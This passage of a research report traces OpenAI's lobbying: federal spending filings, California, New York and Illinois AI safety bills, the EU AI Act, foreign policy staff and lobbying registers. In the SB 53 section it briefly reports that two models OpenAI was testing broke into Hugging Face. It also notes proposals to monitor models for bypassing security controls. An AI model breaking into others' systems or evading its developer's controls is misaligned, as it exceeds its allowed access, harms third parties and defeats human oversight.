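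Those two numbers don't fit the companies' own reports. If $7.5 million is an increase of 22%, the second-quarter total must have been about $6.15 million. But The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives $1.2 million for OpenAI, $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.25 million for Nvidia in that quarter. Those add up to $4.42 million, which leaves about $1.7 million unexplained.

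Adding outside firms' fees to the companies' totals would produce a gap of this kind. Corrections to the second-quarter forms could also produce it, but only if they raised the three sums by nearly 40%. If double counting is the cause, the true third-quarter total would be nearer $5.4 million than $7.5 million, but the 22% rise could still be about right because the same error would affect both quarters.

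Neither version gives OpenAI's share. If its spending rose at the average rate, it reported about $1.46 million, which would be another record. But OpenAI's spending could have stayed flat if Anthropic or Nvidia accounted for the whole increase.

### How the listed issues changed

The earliest filings mention particular bills. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* covers the work of two outside lobbyists, Tony Samp and Steven Phillips, and links it to four bills from 2023 and 2024:

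- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates.
- The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act would have made federal agencies follow the government's guidelines on managing AI risks.
- The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would have placed reporting and testing duties on some AI systems.
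- The CREATE AI Act would have given academics access to computing power, which OpenAI's policy researchers had recommended in 2020.

The filings do not reveal whether OpenAI supported any of these bills. They do at least tell a reader which texts to look up.

The outside firms' registrations added new subjects over time. Akin listed computing, science and consumer safety in November 2023. Two months later, Hogan Lovells listed the same subjects, but with copyright in place of consumer safety. Miller Strategies added energy after the 2024 election. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's own list of lobbying subjects was AI in general, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported nearly the same list for the second quarter of 2026.

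This fits OpenAI's change between 2023 and 2026 from a developer worried about fake election videos, among other things, to one that needed enormous data centres and had authors suing it. But the bill numbers come from outside lobbyists and the vaguer list comes from OpenAI, so part of the apparent change may be a difference in how the two fill in forms. The absence of the word "safety" also doesn't show that OpenAI stopped lobbying on safety, since "artificial intelligence" could cover it.

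In June 2026, Altman went to Washington to argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing new models, and to ask Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). These were probably OpenAI's most important requests of the quarter, but readers could not have guessed either from the issues that Axios found in its filing. Anthropic was more specific in its report for the previous quarter, which listed "acceptable use policy", the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon.

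### Comparison with larger technology companies

OpenAI still spends much less on federal lobbying than most large technology companies. The table uses the second-quarter figures from The Next Web.

| Company | April–June 2026 | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | 5 times as much |
| Amazon | $4.36 million | 3.6 times |
| Google (Alphabet) | $3.57 million | 3 times |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | 2.2 times |
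| Nvidia | $1.25 million | About the same |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million | |

The gap between OpenAI and the largest technology firms has narrowed. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, almost nine times as much as OpenAI. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta was still the biggest spender among the large technology firms in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million. OpenAI's spending grew fast, but so did Nvidia's, which rose nearly eightfold in 2025 to almost $5 million while export controls threatened its sales.

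The larger companies also have far more lobbyists. Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Those numbers probably include people at outside firms, so comparing them with the four employees listed on OpenAI's form would be misleading.

Total spending exaggerates how much more Meta and Microsoft lobby on AI than OpenAI does. Meta also lobbies on children's online safety, encryption and cross-border data transfers, and Microsoft on tax and software patents, whereas nearly everything OpenAI lists concerns AI. Companies don't divide their spending by issue, so nobody can separate out the AI share. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, but that sum must include contracts in which AI was one subject among several.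 Even so, it suggests that OpenAI paid for only a small part of the lobbying on AI that year.

### Altman's denial of a "massive lobbying campaign"

In June 2026 Altman said OpenAI had not run a "massive lobbying campaign". This was reasonable judged by federal spending alone. The latest public figure at the time was $1.02 million for the first quarter, a seventh of what Meta had reported for the same months. It was also tiny for a company whose quarterly revenue would reach $10 billion by September.

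The trend makes the remark less convincing. OpenAI's lobbying spending in the quarter when Altman spoke was its highest so far, nearly twice that of a year earlier. Altman was also lobbying in person. He met the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and Senator Bernie Sanders on the June visit, according to Semafor. Asking members of Congress for funding, or asking them not to pass a licensing law, is lobbying under the Act. OpenAI would have had to include the cost of those meetings in its $1.2 million, even if Altman spent too little of his time on them to count as a lobbyist.

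If Altman meant OpenAI's political work as a whole, the federal reports can't support his claim, because they omit most of that work. OpenAI's January advertisement for someone to lead state policy, which described the work in campaign language, suggests the claim is wrong.

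## State legislation

By late 2026 Congress hadn't passed a general law on AI, so the US laws that most directly bind OpenAI as a frontier developer are state laws. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures in March 2025. That August, OpenAI (2025) put the number at about 1,000. Most bills fail, but the few on frontier safety could change how OpenAI tests and documents its models.

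Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that California, where Democrats have a supermajority, became one of the likelier places for new AI rules because of deadlock in Washington and President Trump's hostility to AI regulation. In May 2026, Chris Lehane said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that states like California were always going to regulate AI, and that the only open question was "what kind" of rules they would pass.

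### How a company works on a state bill

A state bill usually goes through committees and a full vote in each chamber before the governor signs or vetoes it, and a company can try to change it at every stage. The company often starts by sending a letter to the bill's author. It writes "oppose" if it wants the bill to fail, or "oppose unless amended" if it would drop its opposition in exchange for changes. In California, committee staff list these positions in the analysis that legislators receive before they vote.

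The bargaining is mostly private. Lobbyists give redrafted clauses to the staff of a bill's author, and the public later sees the new text but not who suggested it. Testimony is easier to follow. In December 2025 Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, told a California panel that developers shouldn't have to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a model's training data, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reported.

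Once a bill has passed, the decision rests with the governor. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a typical letter at this stage, urges California governor Gavin Newsom to approve safeguards for children who use companion chatbots. Lehane told Politico that governors were "incredibly important" to OpenAI's work. He thought Newsom and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, were especially sensitive to the risk that strict rules would reduce their states' income from AI. In California, a company can also take a proposal directly to voters, as OpenAI and a child safety group planned to do in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

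### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 in 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, also describes SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It would also have had to assess the model's risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. A new state board would have set the auditing standards and updated the list of covered models. Companies that broke the rules could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

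OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August 2024, shortly before the final votes. In OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Jason Kwon told Wiener that OpenAI shared the goal of safe development but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He argued that federal agencies know far more than a state does about the chemical, biological and nuclear threats the bill dealt with, and that if states competed with them for scarce experts, both would have too few. He also warned that the bill could slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and weaken the United States against China. He thought states should deal with narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help get data centres and power plants built.

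Kwon's point about expertise was reasonable, but he offered little in place of the bill. He named three federal bills that OpenAI supported: one that would have given the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, the CREATE AI Act, and one on AI education. As he described them, none would have required developers to test a model before releasing it, so safety testing would have remained voluntary if California had followed his advice.

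Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). He said OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", which was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new board, but he objected to a state enforcing them, not to what they required of developers. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would, and noted that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for a federal one. More than two years later, his prediction about Congress has held up. He also dismissed the warning that companies would leave, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

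Two former OpenAI researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, also criticised the company's opposition and its approach to safety, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill because it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. OpenAI's main argument was different. Many others had also lobbied against the bill, including large technology companies, investors and several California members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI may have contributed to the veto, but Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill without its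 letter.

### SB 53 and the request to Newsom

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. It is a transparency law and much milder than SB 1047. In its final form, its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

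- publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- give employees who work on these risks a way to report concerns anonymously

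The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It sets no required level of safety for models. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the law as a way to make the leading developers' existing promises legally binding.

Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53. In Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had either signed the European Union's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not mention SB 53 by name. The code is a voluntary document that helps developers show they are obeying the AI Act,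 and CAISI is a Commerce Department body that tests models. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had an agreement with CAISI, so it would have qualified on both grounds.

Lehane argued that this would spare companies duplicate work and that federal testers had access to sensitive information California lacked. He compared a bad state law to the California Environmental Quality Act, which many people blame for slowing construction.

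His critics objected that a company could sign the EU code and then break it, and California would have had no power to enforce it. CAISI agreements were voluntary, so a developer could leave one at any time. The EU code also required companies to publish safety documents only where necessary, whereas SB 53 required publication outright. These objections are convincing. California could have avoided duplication by accepting the same paperwork for both purposes, while keeping its power to check that companies did what they had promised.

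Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily afford to follow. SB 53 already had a revenue threshold of $100 million, so its heaviest duties would not have applied to most start-ups.

The legislature narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes since its earlier vote.

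| Provision | Earlier version | September 2025 version | Did Lehane's letter ask for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Removed | No |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | Partly, by asking for relief for smaller developers |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million | No |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state | No |
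| Some types of safety incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only if they cause harm | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors | No |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Preempted by the state | No |

The law does contain a limited version of what Lehane wanted. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules on reporting incidents, which a company can then follow instead of the state's. The option covers only one of the law's duties and does not extend to the EU code. After Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the law as a path toward harmonisation with the federal government.

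Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. OpenAI's formal position is less clear. The committee's summary named five business groups that opposed the bill or wanted it amended, but did not name OpenAI. Anthropic supported the bill. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. Lehane has since listed it among state laws that OpenAI "has supported", which is accurate only for the period after the signing, when support could no longer affect the vote.

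### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

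In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session. This gives companies several more months to lobby after both chambers have voted. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025. The agreed changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, lowered the highest fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, so New York's reporting rule will be stricter than California's when the law takes effect in January 2027.

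Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the act, mostly by pressing Hochul to bring it close to California's SB 53. Calvin is not a neutral source, because Encode sponsored SB 53 and OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on it.

### Testing the claim of influence

Curi did not explain how OpenAI had "successfully influenced" the California and New York laws. The claim is plausible for New York because the act changed in the direction that Calvin says OpenAI wanted, and Lehane claimed particular success in working through the two governors. The agreement between a lobbyist and his critic is useful evidence, although both might exaggerate, Lehane to advertise his skill and Calvin to warn people about it. Hochul's spokespeople did not respond to Politico, and other technology companies also had reasons to want a milder law, so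 outsiders cannot tell how much of the change OpenAI caused.

The evidence for California is weaker. Newsom and the legislature rejected most of Lehane's main request. OpenAI did benefit from the lower fines and from the removal of the audits, which came after Lehane's letter, but the letter mentioned neither. OpenAI's lobbyists may have asked for more in private than Lehane did in writing. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Politico that no single stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. A governor's office would probably say so regardless, but the text of the law gives her denial some support.

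### Illinois and the liability bill

In spring 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit AI developers' liability for harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* described the industry's worry that open-ended liability could slow the development of advanced systems. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the developer might face claims from every patient. The counterargument is that liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no legislator has thought of. The maximum fines under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are low for a company of OpenAI's size, so the threat of lawsuits may be a stronger incentive than either law.

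OpenAI's support for the bill disappointed some of its employees. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The timing suggests that the employees' reaction mattered, but the bad publicity could also explain the change.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law has disclosure and reporting duties like those in California and New York. It also adds independent audits, which California had dropped, and large frontier developers will need one every year from 2028.

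Calvin had expected OpenAI to press Illinois to copy the other two states and leave out the audits. He told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised, and that OpenAI's earlier work in the states had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", while Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. Calvin often opposes OpenAI, so his view is good evidence that the company had changed its approach. But OpenAI endorsed the bill late, in mid-May, when legislators were about to advance it and had until the end of the month to finish. It may have preferred to support a bill that was likely to pass anyway.

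### Reverse federalism

Lehane explained these endorsements on 15 July 2026 in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wrote that OpenAI would still prefer a single federal law, but that reverse federalism could give Congress a standard to adopt later.

He said every state should require developers to do three things: have a documented safety framework and disclose their risk assessments, report serious incidents, and undergo independent audits. He credited California with the disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with the audits.

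Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, and lobbyists persuaded many states to pass privacy laws that were nearly identical to one another. Privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because most people could not sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI wanted relatively strong rules this time, partly to reverse the public's growing opposition to AI.

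It is unclear what should happen when one state wants stricter rules than the others. In July, Lehane warned of "policy creep", in which states add requirements until companies face a patchwork of different rules. He also thought states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts, much as Kwon had argued in 2024. If other states follow this advice, the first large state to pass a law sets the limit for the rest, and a company that softens that state's bill in effect softens later ones too. So far, however, the shared standard has become stricter. Illinois had just added a costly requirement that California and New York lacked, and Lehane had promptly adopted it as part of the standard.

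Reverse federalism also began as a second choice. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in March 2025 Lehane promoted a federal arrangement under which companies that volunteered for reviews wouldn't "have to go through the state stuff". He turned to the states after Congress failed to override their laws. Calvin later joked that the idea "seems kinda like normal federalism", according to The Next Web.

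### OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53

SB 53 was already in force in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that the law's disclosure rules did not cover the attack and that OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily. One of the 2025 amendments probably helps explain why. Under the final text, a developer must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury, or if it meets one of the law's other tests, such as catastrophic harm. Breaking into another company's computers usually meets none of these conditions.

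On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also proposed stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security controls. Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release.

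*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He said smaller developers would find it harder to afford monitoring and security staff, which could give OpenAI a "moat" against competition, but accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had itself warned California a year earlier that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs. The concern would be weaker if California kept the $500 million threshold, because the new rules would then mostly affect companies that could pay.

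The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether there was time to act on it. On 9 September Lehane went further and endorsed four bills that had already passed. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he described them as follows:

| Bill | Subject |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Approval of independent organisations to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence of AI auditors |
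| SB 1119 | Protection of children and teenagers who use companion chatbots |
| AB 1864 | Screening by companies that make synthetic genes or the equipment for it |

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place", a change of emphasis from his warning about policy creep eight weeks earlier.

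Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day as OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement did not help them pass the legislature. It is also unlikely to have decided Newsom's view, unless the company had told his office earlier. Both laws are also fairly lenient. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's system of assessors as voluntary. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers, but other laws determine which companies need an audit. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because California would have its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in 2024 and 2025.

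Nine days later, after further alarm about AI systems escaping control, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### State lobbying records

OpenAI has reported little spending on state lobbying. It first lobbied California officials in 2024, the year of SB 1047, and spent nearly $140,000, according to Piedmont Exedra. In 2025 it spent more than $155,000. By July 2026 its total for California's two-year session had passed $300,000, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI had therefore spent about $145,000 in the first months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

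OpenAI reported spending nearly $140,000 on lobbying in New York in 2025, the year the state passed the RAISE Act. Its reported spending in California and New York that year totaled about a tenth of its federal lobbying spending, although both states, unlike Congress, adopted binding rules on frontier models.

In Illinois, OpenAI registered to lobby, hired an outside firm, Zephyr Government Strategies, and publicly backed two bills. By July it had reported no spending there for 2025 or 2026, but that doesn't mean it did no lobbying. States require companies to report different things, so a national total would combine figures that aren't comparable.

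Other companies spent more than OpenAI in California. Anthropic reported over $200,000 in 2025. Google reported more than $3.5 million that year, after spending $10 million the year before to defeat AI rules and a bill to fund journalism. OpenAI's lobbying budget alone therefore explains little of its reported success with governors. Lehane's friendship with Newsom, or the prospect of jobs and tax revenue from a large San Francisco employer, may have mattered more, and companies don't have to disclose either in lobbying reports.

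## Teams and lobbying outside the United States

OpenAI began lobbying the European Union more than a year before it registered to lobby in Washington. In June 2022, three of its employees met European Commission officials in Brussels to discuss the draft AI Act. At the start of 2023, its whole Global Affairs team had no more than three people.

### The EU AI Act

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated AI mainly according to its use. Software that ranks job applicants or marks exams counted as "high-risk", so its provider would have to document how it worked and make sure people could oversee it. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because one model has thousands of uses. If a recruitment company used OpenAI's GPT-3 to build a tool for ranking applicants, for example, it was unclear whether that company or OpenAI should meet these requirements.

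OpenAI argued that the EU's AI Act should not treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. This would have left most of the duties with companies using the systems, such as recruiters. Microsoft and Google wanted the same. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made OpenAI's case public after TIME obtained documents through freedom of information requests. The documents included a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022.

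In the paper, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though people could use it for high-risk purposes. It described its own precautions, such as a ban on making images of specific people, and worried that the Act would cover all its general-purpose systems by default. It also asked for permission to make safety updates to a system without a long official assessment first. This was probably its most reasonable request, since a developer that finds a dangerous flaw should fix it at once.

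The table compares three other requests with the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 and with the final law.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Separate and lighter duties for "foundation models" | Separate duties for general-purpose models, with more for the most capable |
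| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass as human work | Amendment left out | Amendment left out, but AI-generated content needs labels |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description | Exemption for systems that don't materially affect decisions | Similar exemption, except for systems that profile people |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, read the paper for TIME and concluded, "They got what they asked for." That is accurate for the June 2023 text but less so for the 2024 law. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI's leading models almost certainly exceed the EU threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious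 incidents. OpenAI had also opposed giving regulators access to pre-training data, the datasets from which a model first learns, but Computing reported that the EU granted access to training data in some cases.

It is uncertain how much OpenAI contributed to the changes. Much larger companies had asked for similar things, and ChatGPT's release two months after the paper led legislators to reconsider general-purpose models. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request.

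A Commission official who knew about the June 2022 meeting complained that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like. The paper partly answered this, but mostly by identifying rules to remove. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI accepted a legal duty to label AI-generated content.

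In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave. Earlier that month he had asked the US Senate to license the most powerful AI systems. Wanting licences for a few future systems is consistent with objecting to paperwork for every current one, but the threat made it easy to suspect that OpenAI's support for regulation did not extend to specific rules.

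### The code of practice and simpler rules

In July 2025, the Commission published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI announced within days that it would sign, while Meta refused. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August.

Signing the code was a relatively small burden for OpenAI, because it had to obey the Act anyway and the code offered a clearer way to prove that it did. But the code is sometimes more specific than the Act. For example, it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk.

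OpenAI also wanted simpler rules. In a plan for the European economy, it counted more than 100 technology laws and 270 regulators in the EU, according to The Decoder. It broadly supported the AI Act but wanted countries to apply it more uniformly. It also proposed a €1 billion fund for pilot projects and basic AI training for 100 million Europeans by 2030, but committed itself to very little.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. OpenAI had less to gain from a delay than many of its customers, because its duties as a model developer already applied. It would still benefit indirectly if recruiters and schools felt freer to buy tools built on its models.

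### Policy staff abroad

By June 2024 the Global Affairs team had people in Belgium, Ireland, France, India, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. OpenAI had announced its first foreign offices, in London and Dublin, in 2023, and had opened one in Tokyo in April 2024. It already had policy staff in Belgium, France and Singapore when it announced offices in Brussels, Paris and Singapore in October 2024. In April 2024 it hired its first employee in India, the government relations specialist Pragya Misra, more than a year before it announced an office in New Delhi.

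Ireland is especially important to OpenAI because the company's Dublin subsidiary began providing services directly to EU users in February 2024, as The Currency reported. That September, OpenAI's representatives met officials from Ireland's enterprise department at a dinner in Galway, and a formal meeting followed in October. The Currency (2025) described documents naming Martin Signoux, OpenAI's policy lead for Europe, and Julie Lavet. They wanted to promote OpenAI's technology and find out how Ireland would enforce the AI Act.

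In spring 2026 OpenAI filled three senior regional posts within a few weeks. Tom Duff Gordon took charge of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He had spent nearly four years running international policy at Coinbase and more than eight as a banker at Credit Suisse, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Coinbase’s VP of international policy Tom Duff Gordon is leaving*. Sanghyun Lee came from Google to take the Asia-Pacific post. Brent Thomas became head of public policy for Australia and New Zealand on 30 March, after jobs at TikTok, Airbnb, Mastercard and eBay, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI adds former TikTok, Airbnb exec Brent Thomas to Sydney team*.

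All three were experienced corporate advocates, and none had made a career in AI research. Two had worked at companies Lehane knew well, Airbnb and Coinbase, though that may not be why he picked them.

OpenAI had been building contacts in Australia for two years before Thomas arrived. Capital Brief's *OpenAI enlists local lobbyist as regulation looms* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had hired the government relations firm Bourke Street Advisory to represent it to the federal government.

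OpenAI later hired Kate Pounder, the founding chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, for local policy work. Pounder had built a consulting firm with Andrew Charlton, who was assistant minister for the digital economy by the time OpenAI hired her, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Australian lobbying machine takes shape with Kate Pounder hire*. OpenAI opened its Sydney office in December 2025, and the New South Wales treasurer attended the launch, according to AdNews' *OpenAI opens Sydney office* (2025).

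### Lobbying registers in Europe

European registers cover different things from the American one, so nobody can add their figures into a worldwide total.

| Register | Spending | Contacts with officials | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Quarterly, to the nearest $10,000 | Only the chamber or agency | Companies and firms above the legal thresholds |
| European Union | Yearly estimate, in bands | Officials publish their own meetings | Anyone who wants to meet Commission officials |
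| Germany | Yearly, in bands of €10,000 | Not listed | In-house staff and outside firms |
| Ireland | None | Names of officials and types of contact | In-house staff and outside firms |
| United Kingdom | None | Ministers publish their own meetings | Outside consultants only |

The EU register works by restricting lobbyists' access to officials. More than 1,400 Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish the meetings and minutes, according to Transparency International EU (2026). Members of the European Parliament must also publish their meetings, but they can meet unregistered lobbyists. The public can learn who met whom and when, which American LD-2 reports do not show. The register's spending estimates are less dependable. Two watchdog groups told Euronews (2025) that meaningful penalties for inaccurate data would require a legally binding register.

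OpenAI's entry in Germany's lobbying register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists lobbying costs of between €180,001 and €190,000 for 2025, about 7% of what the company reported in Washington that year. It also lists lobbying work equivalent to a quarter of one full-time employee, or roughly 55 working days. That works out to about €740,000 for a full-time employee over a year, so much of the money probably went on outside help or other expenses rather than salaries.

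The German entry also names six lobbyists, including Duff Gordon, Signoux and Lavet. Duff Gordon joined after 2025 ended, so the list and the staff time cover different periods. The entry gives more detail about what OpenAI wants than the company's American filings do. OpenAI wants a "competitive" application of the AI Act in Germany and a German AI safety institute, to which it offers to contribute its experience from other countries.

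Irish lobbying returns omit spending but give more detail about meetings. Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)* records that a delegation led by Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and that Niamh Smyth, a minister, attended an OpenAI event for small businesses. Another Lobbying.ie return covers a one-hour meeting at the annual conference of IDA, the agency that attracts foreign companies to Ireland. These contacts are ordinary for a large foreign employer, and they show how easily business promotion and lobbying mix.

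Britain's register is the narrowest of the five because it omits in-house lobbyists. An OpenAI employee could meet a British civil servant every week without either having to disclose it, although a meeting with a minister should appear in the government's published lists. The best evidence of what OpenAI has argued in Europe has come from freedom of information requests, which produced both the 2022 paper and the Irish correspondence.

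### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI also approaches governments as a supplier. It launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as an overseas extension of Stargate, its $500 billion plan for American data centres. A government might get versions of ChatGPT for schools or public offices, training, support for local start-ups, or help building data centres. In return, OpenAI gains users, possible sites for computing and regular contact with senior officials. Under the programme's original plan, partner countries would also invest in Stargate in the United States.

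Eleven countries had joined by January 2026, each on different terms, according to RTÉ. The agreements below show how much those terms vary.

| Government | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | July 2025 | Memorandum on wider use of AI and economic growth |
| Malta | May 2026 | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens |
| Abu Dhabi | November 2026 | Four agreements on government services, energy, investment and education |
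| Chile | November 2026 | Memorandum on AI in the science ministry, training for civil servants and help for start-ups |

The British memorandum, which Altman signed with the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was about what OpenAI (2025) called the "economic and societal benefits" of AI. Abu Dhabi's agreements with OpenAI went further into the daily work of government. The first pilot there uses AI to help check food imports against regulations, while officials make the final decision, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026).

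Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that Chile's agreement with OpenAI is not binding, requires no investment or purchases, and leaves for later what each side will provide. OpenAI still gets a joint working team with a ministry, which could lead to sales or give it an early chance to comment on future rules. Chile gets free advice, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in what that advice recommends.

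The Chilean agreement also has the support of a US Commerce Department programme that promotes American AI abroad. OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner" of the programme. American backing can reassure a government that wants close ties with Washington, but it may worry one that wants to avoid depending on the United States for public services.

### George Osborne and former British ministers

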